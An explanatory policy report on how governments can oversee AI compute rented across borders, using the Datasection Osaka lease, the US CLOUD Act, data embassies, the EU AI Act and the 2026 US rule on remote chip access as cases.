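# Overseeing AI compute through access rights instead of territorial control

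## Who owns, hosts, runs and uses rented AI compute

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies and researchers use to train and run artificial-intelligence systems, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A large data centre costs so much to build that many AI developers rent capacity instead, often in another country, and send their work there over the internet.

Renting complicates oversight. A government can most directly find out what a set of machines is doing through territorial control, which is legal and physical power over the place where the machines are, including the power to enter it and seize them. The overseer, which may be a state, regulator, treaty body or auditor, often lacks that power. It can then try an access-based arrangement, which relies on rights to information, measurement, entry or cut-off that other parties agree to honour or are legally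 required to honour.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that many American lawmakers consider renting abroad a loophole. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips in overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. In November 2026, a new US rule required a licence for the larger rentals of this kind.

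### Chips and the units that measure them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they carry out many calculations in parallel (Mondaq, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*). Manufacturers put several GPUs, commonly eight, in a server. A cluster is a group of servers linked by a fast network so that they can share one job. A data centre is the building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and an external network connection.

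These machines run two kinds of job, training and inference. Training produces a model. The chips process a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Training a leading model can occupy a whole cluster for weeks or months, whereas inference splits easily into many small requests.

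The size of a computing job, such as a training run, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. The Japanese company Datasection (2025) advertised a cluster of 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips at over 100 exaFLOPS (10²⁰ operations per second). One day at that speed would total about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although no real job keeps every chip at its peak.

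The advertised speed assumed numbers only four bits long. A bit is a binary digit, and a chip gets through short, coarse numbers faster than long, precise ones, so a speed means little without the bit length. US export controls therefore use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Datasection's figure works out to 20,000 trillion operations per second for each B200 chip, and multiplying by four gives a TPP of 80,000. The official rating may be well below that. The law firm AnJie Broad warns in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that a manufacturer's advertised peak is no substitute for the technical data behind a formal classification. Either way, the B200 is far above 4,800, the TPP that Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives as enough to put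 a chip in the top control class. The older Nvidia H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000, calculated from The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which equates 12 million TPP with about 750 such chips.

TPP rates hardware but doesn't measure how long the hardware ran or which workloads it ran. An overseer who knows that a cluster exists still has to find out how many FLOP a given customer used on it.

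### Five roles

Every rented chip involves five roles. The chip supplier designs and sells the chip, usually through a firm that builds it into servers. The owner has bought the servers. The site host provides the building, power and cooling. The operator runs the machines day to day and rents out their capacity. Writers on the subject usually mean the operator when they say "provider". The end user is the party whose work runs on the chips. This may not be the customer who signed the rental contract, since a customer can pass the capacity on.

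One company can fill all five roles. Google designs AI chips, owns them, houses them in its own data centres, runs them, and trains its own models on them. Elsewhere, different companies fill these roles. Fitch, the credit-rating agency, distinguishes the landlords of data centres from "neoclouds", companies whose business is buying AI chips and renting them out. Landlords supply powered space, cooling and network connections on long contracts. 聯合新聞網's *惠譽信評：美國晶片管制將重塑亞洲資料中心融資格局* reports Fitch's view that new restrictions on end users do not release a tenant from its rent. A landlord therefore has fairly little money at stake in who the end user is, whereas a neocloud may have nearly all of its money at stake.

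A planned cluster in Malaysia would divide supply, ownership and use among four companies. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia would make the chips, Aivres would supply the servers, Aolani Cloud would own and operate them, and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, would use them. Aolani's holding company is in the Cayman Islands, which adds another jurisdiction.

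### The Osaka lease

Datasection sold data analysis and marketing services until it turned to AI infrastructure. It is listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, so it publishes notices to investors, which make its first big lease easier to follow than most.

In July 2025 Datasection agreed to buy 625 servers, holding 5,000 B200 chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer GIGA Computing. Its *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025) gives the cost as about $272 million and the destination as a planned data centre in Osaka Prefecture. Datasection was buying the servers at the request of a potential client, "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". Datasection would own them, but it expected advance payments from clients to cover about an eighth of the price.

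Six days later, Datasection announced the lease in its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025), saying it had "indirectly" signed up this client through a partner, NowNaw Japan. The price was $135 million a year for three years, or $406 million in total, and Datasection could extend the term by two years. That is about $3.10 per chip per hour. Two years of payments would equal the purchase price of the servers, not counting electricity, rent and interest. NowNaw had capital of ¥10 million, or about $69,000, and one person held 90 percent of its shares. Datasection had also commissioned NowNaw to develop TAIZA, the software Datasection uses to run its clusters. Datasection withheld the client's name, citing the client's request and a duty of confidentiality.

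In December 2025, the *Financial Times* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Chinese technology group Tencent was the sole client at the Osaka site, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. *Barron's* reported the same, citing a person familiar with the matter. Datasection's chief executive answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. *Barron's* also reported, according to 聯合新聞網's *騰訊遠端從日商取得Blackwell算力 技鋼和英業達是伺服器供應商*, that Datasection failed to get loans from the big Japanese banks because Tencent's involvement raised regulatory and reputational worries.

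If the reports are right, the roles and the governments behind them line up as follows.

| Role | In the Osaka lease | Government that can give it orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Nvidia, with GIGA Computing as server maker | United States; Taiwan for GIGA Computing |
| Owner | Datasection | Japan |
| Site host | The data centre in Osaka Prefecture | Japan |
| Operator | Datasection, with partners | Japan |
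| End user | Tencent, behind NowNaw Japan | China; Japan for NowNaw |

The table simplifies the facts. Datasection runs TAIZA with CUDO Ventures, a London company, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026), so Britain has some control over part of the operator's work. The owner and the site host can also fall under different states' authority. For its next cluster, Datasection chose a building in Sydney that belongs to DigiCo, an Australian property trust, so Australia became the host state (the country where the data centre stands) while the owner remained Japanese. The United States now claims authority over the owner too. Its rule of November 2026 puts obligations on companies outside the country that hold the restricted chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

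A company can impose conditions too. Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, the *Financial Times* reported, and it requires tracking software from Southeast Asian providers that want partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* adds that the instructions were verbal, that Nvidia has not confirmed the quota, and that existing leases are exempt. Nvidia has leverage over neoclouds because they need its next shipment, even though it has no officers to send into their buildings.

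The lease may be over. On 16 November 2026 Datasection cut its sales forecast for the year to March 2027 by 89 percent. 日本時事新聞's *データセクション、売上高予想を1622億円から173億円に下げ 最終赤字15億円へ* (2026) attributed the cut to the cancellation of a large AI contract and delays at new data centres. EconoTimes' *Datasection Cuts Sales Forecast 89% After ¥80 Billion AI Order Is Terminated* (2026) put the lost order at about ¥80 billion. Datasection had been counting on ¥79.9 billion from its existing anchor customer, according to w.media, so the lost order was probably that customer's. It is unclear whether the American rule, which came out on the day of the forecast cut, had anything to do with the cancellation.

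### What the provider can see

How much Datasection could have told an overseer about its customer's work depends on the kind of rental. The three common kinds differ in where the provider's software ends and the customer's begins.

Some customers rent only the use of a model, through an interface. The customer sends text or images to the provider, which runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. Every request passes through the provider's software, so the provider can log, count or refuse it. But if the customer has built an app on the model and serves thousands of its own users, the provider may not know who typed a request.

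A virtual machine gives the customer more freedom. The provider's software divides a physical server into several simulated computers, and the customer can install whatever software it likes on one of them. The provider allocates processors and memory and records how much the customer uses. It does not ordinarily read the customer's programs or data, and encryption can prevent it from doing so.

With a bare-metal lease, the customer gets whole machines and runs its own software directly on them. The provider knows which machines it has rented out and for how long, how much electricity they draw, and how much traffic crosses the network equipment it manages. It sees little of the customer's work on the machines, but it can still switch them off.

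In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers could probably develop ways to tell large-scale training from inference, and to estimate how much compute a job used, from billing records and basic technical data on hardware use, without opening customers' files. Providers would need access to a customer's code and data to learn more detailed facts, such as the type of training data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The paper assessed feasibility and did not test these methods on live customers.

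In its notice, Datasection calls the Osaka contract an "AI Data Center Services Agreement", which could equally describe a bare-metal lease or a set of virtual machines. A customer can also rent the compute out again. Tencent, itself a cloud company, could lease bare metal in Osaka, divide it into virtual machines and rent one to a start-up that sells a chatbot through an interface. Each firm would then know its own customer, but perhaps nobody further down the chain.

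### Four tasks for an overseer

An overseer has to identify the user, measure the use, check what was done and intervene if something is wrong. Heim and colleagues divide the provider's share of this work slightly differently, into securing systems, keeping records, verifying and enforcing. They compare it to the existing legal duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding in specified cases. Banks do much the same when they handle money.

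Identifying the user begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the required checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. In the Osaka case, a contract file in Tokyo presumably identified the user. Two newspapers had to piece that information together from unnamed sources, but a right to read the file would have provided it without a visit to the data centre. The file would not have shown whom Tencent served in turn.

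Measurement requires the operator's meter readings and bills, which can be sent abroad as easily as any other record. But an overseer who has never been inside the building has to trust someone else's assurance that the meters cover all the machines.

Territorial control helps an overseer less than one might expect in checking what the software did. A Japanese inspector could not tell by looking at the racks. He could seize the disks, but if the customer had encrypted them, he would still need the key, which the customer might keep in China.

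Several parties could have intervened. Datasection could reportedly end the agreement if the United States changed its rules. The site host could cut the power, and Nvidia could hold back later shipments, though it could not recall chips already in Osaka. Each of these steps requires a company that is willing to act or a government that can make it act. Only Japan could have sent officers into the site even if everyone inside objected. But the country with the grievance was the United States, which had no territorial authority in Osaka and would have had to work through contracts, suppliers and the consent of others.

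The same split recurs wherever one country's rules apply to chips housed in another country. It raises the question of which of the four tasks require control of the territory and which require only a right that someone will honour.

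## Legal powers over computers in another country

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and events. International lawyers separate the authority to make rules from the authority to enforce them. A state may make rules for its own companies wherever they work, and sometimes for foreigners abroad, but its power to enforce them is much narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. American officials can therefore fine a Texan company for what it does in Osaka, but they can't enter a data centre there and copy the disks without Japan's permission.

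To oversee computers in another country, a government has to find a person or company that it can punish or reward at home and that has some control over those computers. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call the legal basis for claiming authority over those computers a "jurisdictional hook". They caution that such a claim does not guarantee control. Whether a government obtains the data, or gets the computers restricted, depends on its enforcement power, the cooperation of the company involved and any agreements with other states.

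### Six grounds for a claim

| Ground | Who must obey | What the overseer can demand | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's nationality | The company that runs the machines | Customer files, usage records, any stored data the company can open | A local operator, encryption keys that only the customer holds, a contrary order from the host state |
| Origin of the chip | Buyers and holders of the chip | Limits on resale and use, on pain of losing later shipments | Chips from another country, smuggling |
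| User's headquarters | The company whose work runs on the chips | Its logs, code and models | A user based elsewhere, or one hidden behind a front company |
| Access to the overseer's market | Any company that sells there | Documents, tests, withdrawal of the product | Staying out of that market |
| Contract | The parties that signed | Whatever they agreed, such as records or audits | Refusal to sign, subletting to someone who didn't sign |
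| Treaty | The states that joined, which then bind their own companies | Whatever they agreed, including entry by foreign inspectors | Refusal to join, withdrawal, poor enforcement at home |

Several governments can have a claim to the same machines, as in the Osaka lease. If the user there was Tencent, China could order Tencent to hand over its logs and models, and few other governments could.

A government can also use the location of customers' headquarters to decide which customers a provider may serve. The United States cannot easily command Tencent, but it can forbid a provider to serve companies headquartered in China.

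Contracts bind only the parties that signed them. Datasection dealt with its client through NowNaw Japan, so a promise from NowNaw to open its records would not oblige Tencent to open its own. A government that is not a party has no claim under the contract and would need a law that lets it see what the parties know.

A treaty can give foreign officials a right to enter the building, which the other grounds generally can't. The host state has to agree to this.

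### The case for the host state

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) argue that states with AI compute in their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI than states without it. They call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and even the smallest state has it. A host state could require a legal check when a customer's code and data arrive at the data centre, such as an audit of the training data before a training run begins.

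To find out which states could do this, the three researchers took a census of six large cloud companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These companies divide their services into cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres in one area. Customers choose the region where their work runs. The researchers listed every region on the companies' websites and customer interfaces as of October 2023 and recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent there. They also interviewed ten people from policy, research and the cloud companies.

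The census covered 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent at least one of the chips it tracked in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together nearly as many as the other 28 countries combined. The H100, the newest chip in the census, was available in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

The researchers sorted countries by the best chip on offer. Seventeen countries, including the United States and China, formed the "Compute North". They had the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, which are suited to training. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the V100, a 2017 chip that is too slow for most large training runs but adequate for inference. These countries could decide what AI systems run locally but had less say over how developers build them. The remaining countries, the "Compute Desert",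 had no AI chips from these companies.

The census counted a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands. Cloud companies keep their chip counts secret, and none of the interviewees would give a figure. They generally agreed that American regions probably held more of any given chip, so China's lead in the number of regions is a poor measure of total compute. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, clusters that firms build for themselves and smaller cloud companies, so it would not have included a neocloud such as Datasection.

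The mobility of training jobs is a harder problem for the argument. Interviewees said that training compute stayed concentrated in the United States partly because developers elsewhere could send their training jobs there with little loss of performance. Applications such as voice assistants, however, need machines close to the user, because distance causes delay. If so, a host that attaches strict conditions to training can lose the customer to another country, while it has a firmer hold on inference for its own population. Compute North countries would then have the better chips, but their customers could leave more easily. The main hosts could avoid this by all adopting the same rule together, though that would take a treaty or something close to one.

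The same team's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels of a country's sovereignty over compute: how much compute is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. Their new census added three European cloud companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had data centres that were both on their territory and owned by a domestic cloud company.

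The two censuses covered different companies, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable trend. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has built a measurement method on the same approach. Its post *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges the same main limitation, that the method shows which chips are available in a place but not how many.

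### Ownership and chip supply

The 2024 study explicitly left out the nationality of the cloud companies. Richardson and colleagues examined it by using public information to record who operated 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of total investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of total investment, most of it inside China.

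From these figures the authors estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. An industry estimate put 54 percent of world capacity on American soil, which leaves 46 percent abroad. If American companies run 48 percent of that:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76 percent figure is rough, as the paper acknowledges. Investment is a loose proxy for compute because land, labour and imported equipment cost different amounts in different places. The operator is unknown for 36 percent of the investment, and some of those operators may be American, which would raise the figure. Counting Chinese projects missing from the data would lower it. Even so, the estimate shows that a map of where computers are located can badly understate what a government with large cloud companies can demand.

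The United States also has leverage through chips. In every AI project whose GPUs could be identified, an American company had designed them. This leverage can work even where the operator is local.

A cluster planned in Malaysia shows how several countries can have different legal powers over the same computers. In the 2023 census, Malaysia had one cloud region, with nothing better than the V100, which put it in the Compute South. The cluster that Aolani Cloud planned there for ByteDance, with 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would be far more powerful than that label suggests. Malaysia could send inspectors into the building or require an audit before any training. The United States would have a strong claim through the chips but none through the operator's nationality, because Aolani is not American and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. China could order ByteDance to produce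 records of what it ran.

The position changes if the operator is American. AWS opened a cloud region in Malaysia in 2024, and the US government can order AWS to hand over records from it without asking Malaysia. Malaysia's territorial claim is the same at both sites, but American access to customer records depends heavily on the operator's nationality. The operator's home state may be able to obtain the records most easily, even though the host state has the best claim to enter the site.

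Host states have begun to respond. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many countries now want full operational control over cloud services, and that some insist on majority local ownership. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, and aims to keep non-EU companies from operating the infrastructure for sensitive work. An overseer can rely less on the provider's nationality as such rules spread.

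### The US CLOUD Act

The best-known law that reaches data abroad through the provider is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. It grew out of a warrant that American investigators obtained in 2013 for a Microsoft customer's emails, which Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that a US warrant did not apply to data in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then dismissed it as moot.

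The US CLOUD Act requires providers of communications or remote computing services to preserve or disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored in the United States or abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe this as a power over American companies, but the Act can also apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States for American courts to have authority over them.

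Investigators need stronger justification as the information becomes more sensitive. They can get a customer's name, address, length of service and means of payment with a subpoena. They generally need a court order for other records about the customer, which probably include logs of machine use. The order must be based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. They normally need a warrant to get the content of stored files, and a warrant requires probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime.

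The Act is most useful to an overseer of AI compute for identifying the customer. Suppose American prosecutors suspect that a front company has rented a thousand GPUs from AWS in Frankfurt to break sanctions. They can ask AWS in the United States who pays the bill, without needing German officials to let them into the data center. With a further order, they could probably learn when the machines ran and how much computing the customer used.

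The Act serves criminal investigations, and a large training run is not in itself a crime, so the Act offers no basis for routine monitoring. It doesn't require a provider to create records it never kept, or to decrypt files when only the customer has the key. On a bare-metal lease, the provider may have little to hand over beyond the contract, the bill and the power readings. The Act covers computing services only if they are offered to the public, and it is debatable whether a private lease of an entire cluster to one client qualifies.

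A provider can also arrange its business so that it doesn't control customers' data. From 2016 Microsoft offered a German cloud in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee and controlled access to the data. This was meant to leave Microsoft unable to hand the data over. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018 and later closed it, but the design shows how a provider's nationality can stop being useful to an overseer even when the service is still sold under the provider's name.

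### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under a grant of legal immunity. Estonia created the first. It runs most of its public services online and borders Russia, so it wanted a copy of its essential records, such as the land and population registers, somewhere an invader could not reach. In June 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep the copy in a data centre belonging to the Luxembourg state.

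The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects ordinary embassies. It did not clearly cover a rack of servers in a rented room with no diplomats present, so Estonia and Luxembourg wrote a separate agreement. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian space without Estonia's consent, and they may not search or seize the equipment or the data. The building remains on Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg has given up the power to enforce its laws inside the room.

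This makes a data embassy the reverse of most access-based arrangements. Estonia gains secure control over machines in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg loses the power to inspect them even though they are on its territory. That loss hardly matters for a backup of the land register, but it would matter if the guest state filled the room with AI chips. The host would still know how much space and electricity it supplied, and could perhaps guess from the power draw that a large cluster was running. But it could not send an inspector to find out what the cluster was doing unless the guest agreed.

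Who could oversee such a cluster depends on who uses it. If a private company ran its work there under the guest state's law, the guest state could demand records from the company, much as it would at home. If the guest government were training the model, no outside party would have a legal right to inspect the work. The two governments could prevent this by writing oversight into the treaty, for instance by requiring the guest state to declare the number of chips or admit inspectors on request. Estonia and Luxembourg had no reason to write such terms for AI training, because the embassy exists to preserve records.

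Governments have since proposed the same arrangement for AI. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership on AI data centres that included plans for "virtual data embassies" in both countries. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, which describes three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use. In the second, an operator would work under a foreign country's law by agreement between the two governments. In the third, a commercial provider could host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state.

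Under the Saudi draft, foreign law could apply to commercial computing on Saudi soil, not just to a government's backup copies. A foreign overseer might welcome that, since its courts could issue orders about the data. But the overseer would still depend on Saudi Arabia to honour the arrangement, because Saudi Arabia would control the site's land, electricity and road access.

### The EU AI Act and models trained elsewhere

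The European Union has relatively few large AI developers, but most developers want to enter its market, and its AI Act bases jurisdiction on access to that market. The rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market. The European Commission notes in its guidance that they apply even if the company is established elsewhere. In the Act, a model's "provider" is whoever developed it or had it developed, and the term does not refer to renting out machines.

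A developer must therefore answer the Commission's questions about a model trained in Osaka as fully as about one trained in Paris. The technical documentation that the Act requires includes the training time and the compute used for training, for example in FLOP. Compute also affects which duties apply, because the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At its advertised peak speed, the Osaka cluster could exceed that threshold in little more than a day, though a real training run would probably take weeks.

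The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can proceed in steps:

1. It can ask the developer for its documentation and for any other information necessary to assess compliance. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and the developer "shall supply the information requested".
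2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* provides for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as a Commission spokesman emphasised on 11 September 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

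The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

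Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions from the Commission. One set, on safety and security, covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether outsiders evaluate the models independently, and how the companies monitor them after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Commission. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

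The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which can be confusing because the Act also provides for simple requests about some AI systems, as opposed to models, that a company may leave unanswered. Article 91 contains no such option for general-purpose models. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing the replies as of 11 October 2026, some of them from Chinese companies, and the requests were not themselves a finding of wrongdoing.

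These powers have broad geographic reach but can reveal only limited information about compute. The questions that Mondaq describes concerned safeguards and training data. The Commission could also ask how many FLOP a training run used, but it would have to rely on the developer's answer. Articles 91 and 92 do not let it enter a foreign data centre to read the meters, or order the operator of the machines to confirm the number. Inspections of company premises are possible for certain AI systems, Mondaq notes, but the two articles contain no equivalent power for models. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Those tests could reveal a good deal about what a model can do, but very little about where or on how many chips it was trained.

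A developer can also stay out of the market. Tencent has released several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A company that trains and uses a model only outside the EU may have no duties to EU regulators. Market access therefore works best on companies that earn money in Europe and worst on secret or military projects, whose training runs an overseer might most want to know about.

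### Opposite orders from two governments

A provider with machines in one country and a head office in another can face conflicting legal demands. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, although the provider may be able to rely on another legal ground for the transfer. China's Data Security Law of 2021 is stricter, and forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American warrant under the CLOUD Act can conflict with either law.

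A provider in that position usually begins by trying to narrow the request or by asking the investigators to go through the host state's courts under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which commits states to gather evidence for each other. That route respects the host's authority but can take many months. The provider can also challenge the order. The CLOUD Act provides a special procedure for this if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with the US government. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. In other cases, the provider has to rely on American courts' general willingness to weigh both countries' interests.

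A court that weighs both countries' interests may still enforce the order. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt penalties of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that Chinese law forbade them to comply and that the investigators should use the treaty channel. The courts accepted that the conflict was real but held that the American interest outweighed it, partly because earlier requests through that channel had produced little. The banks had branches and accounts in the United States that they could lose. A provider with no American business would have had less reason to take the order seriously.

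When neither government gives way, the provider has to compare penalties. The host state can arrest staff and seize equipment, while the overseer can impose fines at home or close its market to the provider. Microsoft's position in France illustrates the difficulty. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

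Governments can resolve a conflict between their laws by agreement, as the EU and the United States did over bank payment records. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, kept copies of its data in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed those records for terrorism investigations, and European regulators later found that SWIFT had broken data-protection law by complying. SWIFT then reorganised its system so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe, beyond the reach of the subpoenas. A 2010 treaty between the EU and the United States restored access on conditions. The US Treasury sends each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that it meets the treaty's terms before SWIFT hands over the data.

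A similar agreement for compute would let an overseer request usage records from a foreign provider after the host state had checked the request. The provider would no longer have to choose between two penalties. But the host could block any request, so the agreement would work only between governments that both wanted the oversight.

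## The American rule on renting restricted chips abroad

On 19 November 2026 the United States began regulating the rental of AI compute in other countries, without an agreement with any of the host states. It claims authority over these rentals because of the chips' origin. A company that ships restricted chips to a data centre abroad, or already holds them there, now needs an American licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. This is the largest attempt so far to govern compute through access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule. It departs from what BIS had told cloud companies for years.

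### Why renting was legal

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). A company that might need a licence to ship a server to Shanghai could therefore let a customer there use the same server in Singapore without one.

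The distinction became important for AI after October 2022, when the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. A year later BIS moved to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), exporters would need a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if they were "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023.

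The word "for" was ambiguous. If a Chinese company rented time on a chip owned by a Japanese company, the regulation did not expressly say whether the chip was "for" the Chinese company. Companies behaved as though it was not. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there were renting them to Chinese companies. Smuggling into China probably accounted for some of the imports too.

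The Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, which would have rationed chips by country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups: a US-led group with almost unlimited access, embargoed countries with none, and dozens of countries in between, such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Each country in the middle group had a national cap measured in TPP. An operator there could get chips beyond the cap if it was approved as a "validated end user", which meant accepting security conditions and reconsidering its business with embargoed countries. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence.

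Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). BIS instead issued a narrower warning. It said chip sellers should treat plans to train AI models for a China-based company, at a data centre anywhere, as a red flag, meaning a sign of a possible violation that they must look into. The feared violation was use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). By that account, BIS did not treat ordinary commercial rental to a Chinese company as an offence in itself.

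In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on sales of some chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. The Federal Register notice capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. It also required the recipient to carry out "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American officials could not inspect the chips in China, so the KYC condition depended on what the Chinese operator reported about its own customers.

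When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, some companies mistakenly thought that the 2023 control had ended too. According to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the control still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Meanwhile, Congress was considering whether to give BIS explicit power over rentals. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS gets most of its authority, so that BIS could require a licence for remote use of a controlled chip as well as for its shipment.

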